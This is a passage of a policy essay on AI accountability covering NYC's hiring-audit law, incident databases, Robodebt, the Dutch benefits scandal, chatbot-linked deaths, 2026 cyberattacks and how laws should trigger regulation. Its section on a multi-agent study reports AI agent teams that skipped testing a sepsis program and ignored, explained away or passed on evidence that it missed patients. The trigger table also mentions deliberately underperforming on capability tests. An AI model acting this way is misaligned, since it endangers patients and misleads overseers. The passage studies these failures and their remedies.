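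Nobody can say how many of the employers with no posted audit broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that companies decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets this description. Two employers could use the same tool, one as the main factor and the other as one factor among several, and only the first would need an audit. An employer with no posted audit may use no such tool, may have decided that the law does not apply, or may have seen a bad result and kept it private. The public cannot tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

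Employers also have a reason not to publish an audit with a low impact ratio. It could help someone sue for discrimination under federal law, and such a case could cost far more than the city's fines, which are at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. This may be one reason the published results look good. In the 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues found, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8.

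The audits often leave out the many applicants who do not state their sex or race. Suppose that 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advance, a ratio of 0.84. If another 20 applicants did not state their sex, and all of them were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 42/120, or 35%, and the ratio would fall to 0.7. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often push a tool below 0.8 in this way. Some auditors also used test data instead of records of real applicants. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, trace part of the problem to the law's rules, which largely let auditors decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

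Even a good audit helps only if people read it. The city keeps no central collection, so applicants have to search each employer's website. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching, even though they knew what to look for. Some employers overwrote the previous year's audit by posting the new one at the same web address. An applicant who finds a worrying audit can complain or decide not to apply, but the employer does not have to offer another way to be assessed unless some other law requires it. The city had received no complaints by September 2024, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

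DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 review by the state comptroller, New York's public auditor. The review found that complaints might not have reached the department that enforces the law anyway, because 75% of the staff's test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never got there. The department had also examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same set.

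The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better complaint handling and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with more money, more staff and more aggressive enforcement overall, which may in time extend to hiring tools. The city has a similar weakness with its own software. It relies on agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026).

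Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers cannot tell whether Local Law 144 has made hiring fairer, less fair or just harder to monitor. Hardly any employer faced a strong audit, so we can learn little from the law's failure about what such an audit could do. The law mainly shows that accountability can fail before anyone has disclosed anything when the company under scrutiny decides whether the rules apply.

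Auditing each tool separately would also miss some harms. In the pymetrics records, several employers' models turned down the same people more often than chance would predict, which impact ratios for each employer do not measure.

### Who answers after something goes wrong

If people hold companies to account for harm, a company that is easy to identify should have more trouble avoiding questions than an anonymous one. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) looked for this pattern in 962 incidents and 4,743 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm involving AI.

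The database's editors tagged 163 reports about 48 incidents as responses. The tag was for official statements by a system's developer or operator, but 97% of the tagged reports did not fit. Many either quoted a spokesperson who blamed a customer or supplier, or described what victims and lawmakers did. In the few official statements, the developer or operator promised to learn from the incident but did not explain what would change.

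A single known organisation had both built and operated the system in about 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a response. Incidents in which nobody knew who was responsible, mostly involving deepfakes, made up 9% of the total but 29% of those with a response. The database lists 21 responses to an incident in which students at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of classmates, including parents' demands, a police investigation and calls for new laws.

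The comparison is weaker evidence against accountability than it first appears. The responses in the deepfake cases came mainly from victims, parents and officials, who may have acted because they had no company to pursue. The database also relies on English-language news and a few active contributors, so its percentages do not describe AI harm in general. The comparison still suggests that knowing who is responsible achieves little without a way to hold them accountable.

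Detroit's police tightened their rules on facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. In the few cases where users of a large technology company's product got a substantial response, lawmakers or existing trade and data laws had usually forced it. Richards and colleagues also found tentative signs that harmed organisations get better treatment than harmed individuals. Microsoft answered public anger over its racist chatbot Tay with a blog post, but when another of its systems harmed an organisation, it opened an investigation within a month.

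Accountability can also reduce transparency. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines how nine dangerous industries, including aviation and nuclear power, collect reports of accidents and near misses. A reporting system meant for learning needs people to volunteer their own mistakes, and they are less likely to do so if the organisation receiving the reports can fine them. Few systems therefore manage both learning and accountability. American aviation has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. Wei and Heim suggest that AI may also need separate channels, one for learning and another that lets the public trigger an investigation.

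### When one agent is responsible for safety

Responsibility can disappear inside an organisation even when everyone means well, because each person assumes someone else will deal with a problem. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found it among AI agents and tested several remedies.

In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents. All the agents in a run used the same Claude model. They had records of 400 patients to learn from, and the researchers tested the finished program on 100 others, 28 of whom had sepsis. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient.

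Nobody could meet both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the budget allowed at most 14 treatments:

14 × $4,000 + 86 × $500 = $99,000

A program that stayed within the budget would miss at least half of the 28 sepsis cases, even if it never treated a healthy patient. The agents had to decide which goal to compromise.

Teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable model, caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than a single agent did, by 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and only about one with Sonnet 4.6. Agents in a team were less likely to run the finished program on real data. When they noticed that it missed patients, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to someone else.

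The researchers then changed how the team worked. One version gave all the agents a group chat, and others added reviewers. Another made one programmer agent responsible for the whole program's safety and let it change any file. In another, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the finished system. They also estimated how much of each improvement came from agents testing the program, noticing harm and trying to fix it.

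| Change to the team | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Gain left after accounting for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does everything | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

These averages cover five models. The gain from group chat was not statistically significant. It helped the two most capable models somewhat, but not reliably. Reviewers did not close the gap either, even when their instructions stressed safety, which fits Perrow's warning that safeguards also add complexity. A safety lead worked well with three models and unevenly with the other two. Only the lead and the document together consistently brought teams up to the level of a single agent.

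The two columns of figures show that most of the gain from a safety lead disappears once the estimate accounts for testing, noticing and fixing, so the lead seems to help because it means someone does those things. The document, by contrast, hardly changed how often agents tested the program but seems to have made each of them more cautious.

The remedies ranked similarly in a second task, where a news recommender had to choose between avoiding misinformation and attracting views. In that task, the combined remedy closed only part of the gap for one model, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap. When agents wrote consulting proposals, some for unethical clients, an independent ethics lead raised the ethics scores of teams running on Opus 4.1 above those of a single agent.

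The experiment has limits as evidence about real organisations. Catching more sepsis cases meant spending more and probably treating more healthy patients, so the remedies partly changed which goal the team preferred. The language model that judged from the transcripts whether agents had noticed harm had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support its judgements with quotations. All the models were Anthropic's. But for a given model, ability and task were the same in every arrangement, and the outcome still depended heavily on who had the duty and the authority to act. This is close to the comparison of the two welfare offices.

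### Do these features make systems safer?

Safer systems may be more transparent even if transparency is not what makes them safer. American banks have to give reasons when they refuse credit, but they also face regular inspections and lawsuits. If credit scoring does less harm than a system in another sector that gives no reasons for its decisions, the inspections may account for more of the difference than the explanations.

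Careful companies may likewise publish more. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes differences in disclosure mainly to how much each company prioritises it, not to industry-wide pressures. The three top scorers in the Transparency Index sell mostly to other businesses, which may ask for documents before they buy. In either case, a high score could predict good practice in general, but forcing a careless company to publish the same documents would not make it careful. Nobody has yet shown that high scores predict good practice, because the index does not record how much harm each company's models do.

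Records of harm can also make an open organisation look more dangerous than a closed one, because other people can count more of its failures. Suppose the welfare office with appeals learns of 600 of its 2,000 errors, while the office without appeals learns of 20 because a newspaper reported them. Anyone who compared the two records would judge the first system 30 times as dangerous.

Studies that change one feature and keep the rest the same avoid most of these problems. By this standard, the evidence for explanations is weakest, since on average they did not improve joint decisions and sometimes made mistakes harder to catch. There is some evidence that disclosure helps when it embarrasses companies that can fix the fault, as it did with facial analysis. The clearest gain came from giving a particular agent the duty and the power to make the whole system safe, but this has so far been shown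 only in simulations.

A welfare office could test the same idea on real people at little cost. Among claimants whose payments are delayed, it could randomly give half a written reason, a quarter the name of an official who can restore payments, and a quarter the usual letter. After three months, it could check a sample from each group and count how many families whose payments were wrongly delayed had received their money.

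## Whether serious harm has come from narrow or general systems

People who think narrow systems do most of the serious harm usually cite Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, two of the worst large-scale failures in welfare payments. Both involved simple software. People who worry more about general-purpose systems cite users who died after long conversations with chatbots, and the rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks in autumn 2026.

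### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services designed Robodebt to recover overpaid benefits from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme relied heavily on "income averaging", according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, the country's financial regulator. A person's entitlement depended on their income each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme spread the income evenly over the period and treated any difference from what the person had reported as a sign of overpayment.

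Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then loses her job. For the next 13 fortnights she receives benefits and correctly reports no income. The tax office records her income for the year as A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. Robodebt would therefore calculate that she had A$13,000 of unreported income while she was out of work, a mistake anyone could see from her last payslip.

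An Australian Senate committee's report, *Accountability and justice*, estimates that the Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. It also quotes the commission, a public inquiry, as calling Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Reuters (2025) reported that the inquiry found the scheme had caused multiple suicides.

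The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that officials persisted with it until November 2019. People could appeal, and many won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes numerous tribunal decisions against income averaging, none of which stopped the scheme. Other people could not respond to the letters because of disability, disadvantage or distress. The department's markers meant to protect vulnerable people often lapsed.

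The government later cancelled the debts and paid compensation. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026. Reuters put the total cost of repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion, more than the scheme had claimed in debts.

Robodebt had no generality and hardly any capability, since a clerk with a calculator could have done its arithmetic. It was harmful because people depended on the money, many people were exposed, debts went out without a proper check, and appeals corrected single cases but left the method in place. It may not count as AI. The EU AI Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so a similar scheme in Europe could be too simple for the Act's high-risk duties to apply.

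The government chose the unlawful policy and the software only applied it, but automation made the policy cheap to carry out. At an hour per case, reviewing the 433,000 cases by hand would have taken about 250 clerks a year, and some of them would probably have noticed that the debts were wrong.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare and can demand it back. During the 2010s it wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. It often reclaimed the whole allowance over a small error, such as a missing signature, which left some families with debts of tens of thousands of euros. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the state later offered each recognised victim at least €30,000.

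*Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) examined the software that the Dutch tax authority used to check applications for childcare benefits. From 2013, a model that learned from past cases scored applications by their risk of being wrong, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, so foreign parents were more likely to be investigated. The officials were not told why an application had scored highly, and parents struggled to find out what they had supposedly done.

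This system was also narrow, but unlike with Robodebt, a person reviewed the score before the decision. The review gave little protection because the officials had no reasons for the score that they could check, and the rules they applied were very harsh. The case supports those who stress setting and accountability, and it counts against the idea that human approval is enough to make a system safe.

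The model's share of the harm is harder to determine. Officials used its scores to choose whom to investigate, but what happened next depended on the law and how officials interpreted it. Investigators also pursued parents through their childminding agencies, without using the model. A fairer scoring system would have spread the investigations more evenly, but families would still have been ruined.

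### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

Between 2024 and 2026, journalists reported that several people, often teenagers, had died by suicide after confiding in a chatbot, sometimes over thousands of messages. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the wrongful death lawsuits that followed, in which families alleged that the chatbots lacked adequate safeguards and contributed to mental health problems. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, agreed to settle several of these cases.

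A settlement does not establish what caused a death. Atherton (2025), an editor at the AI Incident Database, reviews a group of such cases in the database's *AI Incident Roundup* and notes that causality is not always established. He thinks the records still matter because they show how a chatbot can become part of a crisis and sometimes reinforce a person's distress.

These cases give some support to the view that generality is dangerous. Unlike a loan-scoring tool, a chatbot that someone uses for homework can become their confidant the same evening, without anyone having tested or sold it as a counsellor. Mengesha and colleagues cite a survey from October 2025 in which 35% of American adults under 50 used AI tools at least weekly for mental health support.

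But breadth is only part of the explanation. A product's design and who uses it also matter. Companion apps have far fewer users than ChatGPT, yet they are popular with teenagers, and their makers design them to agree with users and validate what they think.

Greater capability does not seem to have made matters worse. Mengesha and colleagues estimate from OpenAI's published figures that ChatGPT's default model gave the desired response in about 40% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm until July 2025, and in about 92% by the end of that year. The newer models were more capable in general, but the improvement may have come more from training on this particular problem.

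### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The centre considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones, but not new in kind. It thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

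According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day. In the spring it received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than seven a day. Investigators suspect AI in many of these cases, but the regulator's figures do not show which tools the attackers used, so AI's share of the increase is uncertain.

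The attacks are good evidence that a model which writes useful software can also help write harmful software, which is one part of the generality argument. They are weaker evidence that the most capable models are the most dangerous, since cheap open models were often good enough for the attackers. If ordinary precautions would have stopped most attacks, the victims' vulnerability explains much of the damage.

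| Property | Robodebt | Dutch benefits | Chatbot deaths | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| High capability | No | No | Moderate | Moderate |
| Vulnerable people or targets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Acts without approval of each step | Largely | No, but officials saw no reasons | Yes | Often |
| Victims could quickly stop or reverse the harm | No | No | No | Rarely |

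Vulnerability and the difficulty of undoing the harm appear in all four columns, while generality appears in only two. This comparison is biased because these cases became well known by going badly. Many welfare offices may use systems with the same properties and never cause a scandal. To find out which properties raise the risk, one would need to compare the failures with systems that did no harm.

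### Narrow tools that could do severe harm

Biological design tools are models trained on biological data, such as protein sequences, that help researchers predict how molecules behave or design new ones. Researchers use them to look for medicines and vaccines, but some of the same abilities could help someone make a disease or toxin more dangerous.

*Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, 2025) assessed 57 leading tools and put 13 in the highest category of concern. Eight of the 13 were fully open, so anyone could download them. The index measures potential for misuse and does not record any actual attacks. Turning a design into something harmful would still take considerable skill and a laboratory.

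Even so, the assessment suggests that narrow systems can be dangerous. Experts rank some of these tools among the AI systems that most need safeguards, although the tools cannot hold a conversation or write a business plan. Some biological models, such as AlphaFold 3, are borderline cases. A general model could also make a specialised one more dangerous by explaining to a novice how to use it.

### How the incident records are built

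Individual cases show that both narrow and general systems can do serious harm. To compare how often they do, researchers use incident databases, the best known of which is the AI Incident Database. It defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment "where an AI system is implicated" (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). Members of the public submit news articles, and a leaderboard encourages them to send more. Editors review the submissions and combine articles about the same event into a single entry.

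The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies each entry with a language model, using the tool Mylius (2025) describes in his *Scalable AI Incident Classification*. The model first summarises the articles about an incident, lists the harms they report, and sorts the incident by type of risk and by cause. It then rates the severity of each harm using only the list of harms, because the commentary in the articles had led to wrong ratings. The tool also assigns each incident to one of the AI Act's risk levels.

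The original version rated ten kinds of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and damage to privacy. The ratings run up to 5, and the tracker treats 4 and above as severe or catastrophic, so a one-point error can make a moderate incident count as severe. Mylius's spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a rating one or two points away from what a person would give. The ratings are also not comparable across kinds of harm, so a 4 for financial loss is not necessarily as bad as a 4 for physical injury. The tracker now covers 1,600 incidents, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports that nobody has yet completed a systematic validation.

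### What the records show

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) reports that the tracker held 1,498 incidents in June 2026.

| Type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 567 | 38% |
| System failures and limitations | 314 | 21% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 243 | 16% |
| Misinformation | 196 | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 7% |
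| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 24 | 2% |

Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation software were among the most common systems in recorded AI incidents before 2023. Since then, deepfake video has appeared in more incidents than all three together. Reports of malicious use rose eightfold between 2022 and 2025, mostly because of scams and disinformation.

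According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, generators of images, voices and video now account for around half of reported incidents. The share of incidents caused intentionally rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and these make up about half of all recorded incidents. Over the same period, the share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell. That share could fall even if failures became more common. For example, if failures rose from 100 to 120 while all incidents rose from 200 to 400, their share would drop from 50% to 30%.

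More incidents are also causing several kinds of serious harm at once, such as injury and financial loss. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *High Severity Multiple Categories*, the number of incidents rated moderate or high in more than one category almost doubled from 2023 to 2024, and malicious use made up a growing share of them. Most incidents are much milder. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents were rated 1 and only ten were rated 5.

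Giudici and colleagues ranked the harms by an index of how concentrated their ratings are, and suggested that those at the top may deserve closer attention. Environmental and infrastructure harms came first, though hardly any incident in the record did serious environmental damage. The ranking is a poor guide to which harms are worst because the index rises whenever most incidents have the same rating, even a low one. They acknowledge that a high value does not by itself mean greater severity.

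These trends don't show whether narrow or general systems do more harm, because the tracker sorts systems by purpose, not generality. For example, a deepfake generator that only swaps faces is narrow, while a large model that makes videos from text may qualify as general-purpose under the European Commission's guidelines. Often nobody knows which kind a criminal used. Booth found that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer.

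### How many incidents fall outside the AI Act's high-risk uses

The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that 5% of all incidents would fall under the AI Act's bans and 26% under its high-risk rules. The other 69% involve systems classed as limited or minimal risk under the Act. In an earlier snapshot from the initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, the banned share was 3% and the high-risk share was 35%. The high-risk share has probably fallen because deepfakes and scams, which are mostly outside the high-risk list, have become so common.

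The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) found a similar pattern in 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025, taken from a different database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Almost half were outside the Act or sufficiently covered by other European laws, such as those on copyright and data protection. About 10% involved regulated products, mainly medical devices and self-driving vehicles. About another 10% fell under the general headings of the high-risk list, though some did not match any specific use on it. So roughly four in five incidents were outside the high-risk category. The Commission warned that the database's summaries were too brief for exact proportions.

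These percentages cover incidents of every severity. The tracker's chart lets users filter by severity, but its published findings do not break down severe incidents by AI Act level, and readers can infer little about that breakdown from the overall figure. For example, if a tenth of incidents were severe, all or none of them could be among the 69%.

The individual cases suggest that severe incidents occur both inside and outside the Act's high-risk category. A fatal crash of a self-driving car would count as high-risk. According to the Commission, chatbots that offer emotional support mostly would not, unless they count as medical devices or try to read users' emotions, although the most harmful ones might break the Act's bans on manipulation. The Commission also found many political disinformation campaigns that matched no listed use. A list of uses therefore seems to miss some of the worst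 harms from general-purpose systems, particularly when users choose a purpose that the provider never intended.

### Why counting incidents cannot settle the question

Most of what these databases contain comes from journalists. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) combined three of them into a collection of 9,001 incidents since 2016. It then compared 1,901 incidents with the financial filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2%. A harm that no journalist hears about is therefore likely to go unrecorded. For example, the tracker contains few cyberattacks, although security agencies see a great many.

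The databases also differ in what they count. The OECD's monitor listed more than twice as many incidents in 17 months as the AI Incident Database has collected in its whole history. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm and found 77 matches for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained.

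Incident counts also don't measure how many people were hurt. Under the AI Incident Database's method, all the articles about Robodebt count as one incident, as do all the articles about a single fake video of a politician. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem because there is no agreed way to count the harm that one model does to many people.

A larger problem is that the databases do not record how many systems are in use or how often people use them. PPC Land (2026) summarises an analysis by the software company Paligo in which OpenAI appears in 4.6% of incidents, more than any other named company. Paligo attributes such figures to how widely the systems are deployed. A simple ranking by number of incidents can therefore be misleading.

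| | Popular chatbot | Small chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with people in distress | 50 million | 1 million |
| Harmful replies per million conversations | 100 | 1,000 |
| Total harmful replies | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful replies that reach the news | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Recorded incidents | 10 | 1 |

The popular chatbot has ten times as many recorded incidents, but each conversation with it is a tenth as likely to produce a harmful reply. If all the small chatbot's users switched to it, they would get 100 harmful replies instead of 1,000. A regulator with time for only one inspection might still choose the popular chatbot because it does more harm in total.

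Mengesha and colleagues applied this reasoning to real chatbots. From OpenAI's statistics and estimates of web traffic, they calculated that Americans had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimated that the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of harmful conversations therefore rose by a factor of about 1.7, but their share of the total fell from 60% to 33%.

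The totals are probably too high, because OpenAI's percentages came from especially challenging conversations and Mengesha and colleagues applied them to all such conversations on every platform. The direction of the change is more reliable, though not certain. After allowing for errors in their estimates, they put the chance that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen at 59%. They could not reach a classification for cyberattacks, partly because attackers do not report their failures.

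Slow social harms hardly appear in the records. Only 24 of the tracker's 1,498 incidents in June 2026 were socioeconomic or environmental. A chatbot that makes its users' opinions slightly more alike, or a hiring tool that keeps the same people out of work, may never produce an event a journalist can report. One exception in Allmendinger and colleagues' collection is a 2024 change to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. The victims were news organisations, which could measure and publicise the loss.

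The records also contain no catastrophe on the scale of a pandemic. People would expect ten years without one if AI could not cause such an event, but also if such events were possible but rare.

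## Which properties can be known early enough to act on

If lawmakers wait for better records of harm, AI may be much harder to change by the time they act. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. An early British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time the effects of heavy traffic became clear, people had built whole towns around driving.

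The same could happen at the welfare office. Before the office buys a system to rank claims, it can easily choose a different one. Three years later, it may have lost the caseworkers who knew how to rank claims by hand.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI. Governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait.

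The difficulty of the dilemma depends partly on which property triggers the law. Suppose a company budgets for a new model in January and trains it from April to August. A regulator could learn the budget in January and the planned training compute by April, but could not learn what the model can do before August. Staff use the model internally until November, when the company releases it. By the following spring it has ten million users, and the regulator could learn that number then. In the summer a welfare office starts using the model to rank benefit claims, which the regulator could learn at that point. Evidence of wrongly delayed payments would come last.

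### Five triggers compared

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) contains a useful list of what makes a good trigger for regulation. In its annual review of the law's definitions, the state's Department of Technology must consider whether a company can tell before training or release that the law will cover it, how simple that is to determine, and whether anyone outside the company can check. It must also consider similar thresholds in other laws and standards and the views of interested groups.

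| Trigger | When people can know it | Who can check it | How a company could get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company spending | Before the year begins, from the budget | Accountants and tax authorities | Spread the spending among subsidiaries |
| Training compute | Before training begins | The developer, or a regulator with access to its records | Copy a larger model's answers, or let a small model reason for longer |
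| Tested capability | Near the end of training or later | The developer, or outside testers with access to the model | Make the model do badly on the tests, or avoid testing |
| Reach | Months after release | The provider and the operators of apps | Divide users among several versions |
| Setting of use | At the design stage for a task-specific tool, but often after release for a general-purpose model | Inspectors who visit the customer | Describe the system as merely preparatory |

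The properties that people can know earliest tend to be the least useful for predicting everyday harm. People can't tell from a model's budget whether it will rank benefit claims or write children's stories. This is less of a problem for task-specific tools, such as those that score loan applications, because their developers know from the start what the tools are for.

*The Limits of Thresholds*, a paper by the language model developer Cohere, criticizes compute thresholds but accepts that they are practical, since developers often know training compute early and outsiders can verify it. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) compares a trigger based on compute and spending to a tax threshold, which a company's own staff can apply without waiting for a regulator.

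Outsiders can verify compute only if they can see the company's records. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws published by the think tank CSIS, used Epoch AI's public estimates to count the models above 10²⁶ FLOP in May 2026. It found three, all from xAI or OpenAI. The true number is probably higher, since companies disclose little about their training compute.

An early trigger can be crude if the duties that follow are light, but it would be much harder to justify using the same trigger for a ban. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* treats a threshold as a way to pick out models that deserve closer scrutiny, for example through reporting and tests. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, the company loses some staff time, and the regulator gains evidence that it could not have had earlier.

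### The case for regulating large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the trigger for regulation on the company. They compare medicines with banking. American regulators approve medicines one by one, because a pill that has left the factory seldom becomes more dangerous because of what its manufacturer does later. They regulate banks largely as institutions, because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the most advanced AI developers are more like banks, since they keep changing their models and must keep watching for new attacks.

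Their sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is only an illustration, and they suggest that a law could count spending on computing alone. They expect this kind of trigger to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models do. It would also spare start-ups and let a government with few technical experts concentrate on perhaps five to ten American firms.

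They argue in part that some risks come from the developer and not from any model's features. A foreign government might steal a secret training method and use it to build powerful models of its own. An employee might sabotage the systems that the developer relies on for safety, or the developer might quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to prevent such sabotage. A law that only regulated how developers test and release each model would not address any of these risks.

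Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models. One is a skilled autonomous agent that lacks secret information about biological weapons, and the other is much weaker but has some of that information. Each might pass a safety assessment, but the agent could do serious damage if it got the information from the weaker model. Likewise, hundreds of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model, even if each used too little training compute to meet a compute threshold.

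Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn against a trigger based on dangerous capabilities. If a company came under strict rules only after finding that its model could help someone make a virus, it would have a reason not to test for that ability. This would be especially harmful now, because the public depends on developers for much of what it knows about these dangers. With a spending trigger, the test result would not affect whether the law applied, so the company would lose less by running the test.

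Another advantage of Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach is that nobody has to decide what counts as a new model. Developers constantly retrain, combine and adjust existing models, so a law that requires a report for each new model must define how large a change makes a model new. A company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it has found, and also report decisions likely to bring a large gain in ability or a serious risk.

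### What a company's size leaves out

A company that spends $1.2 billion a year could split the work among three subsidiaries that spend $400 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier such a trick would be obvious. This seems right, and a law can add up the spending of all companies under common control.

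Models from other companies are a harder problem. Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best downloadable model in early December 2026 was about three months behind the best closed ones. In October, Epoch AI had estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. If a leading model gains a dangerous ability in January, anyone might be able to download a model with a similar ability by the summer. That model may come from a firm that spends less than the threshold, or from a country where the law does not apply. The attackers of autumn 2026 often used cheap open models of this kind.

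Ball and Ramakrishnan foresaw this objection and admit they have no very good answer. If only a few smaller firms were building the dangerous models, a separate law could cover them. If such models spread widely, governments might try to restrict who can possess them, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would threaten personal liberty and doubt it would work without close international cooperation. They would put more effort into protecting power grids and other vital services. They still want rules for the largest developers, because the newest dangers are likely to appear there first. The lag gives this argument some support, because if those developers had to disclose a dangerous ability promptly, everyone else would have a few months to prepare before it became freely available.

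Small organisations can also cause serious harm with specialised tools. Most makers of biological design tools probably spend far less than $1 billion a year, yet some of the tools could help someone make a disease more dangerous. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, or more so (quoted by CSIS).

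Spending also measures a company's resources better than the danger it poses. One company might spend $1.2 billion on a mediocre model and guard it well, while another spends $300 million on a better model and protects it poorly against theft. A $1 billion threshold would cover only the first. As training methods improve, the money needed to reach a given level of danger will fall, so the threshold would need lowering from time to time.

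The proposal does not cover most everyday harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not consider how to regulate narrow systems such as those that process insurance claims, so their approach would have done nothing about Robodebt.

### What the American states chose

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI that use almost the same triggers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois closely followed the definitions and thresholds in the other two laws. Whether each law applies depends on how much compute went into a model, and its strictest duties also depend on the developer's revenue.

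| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP |
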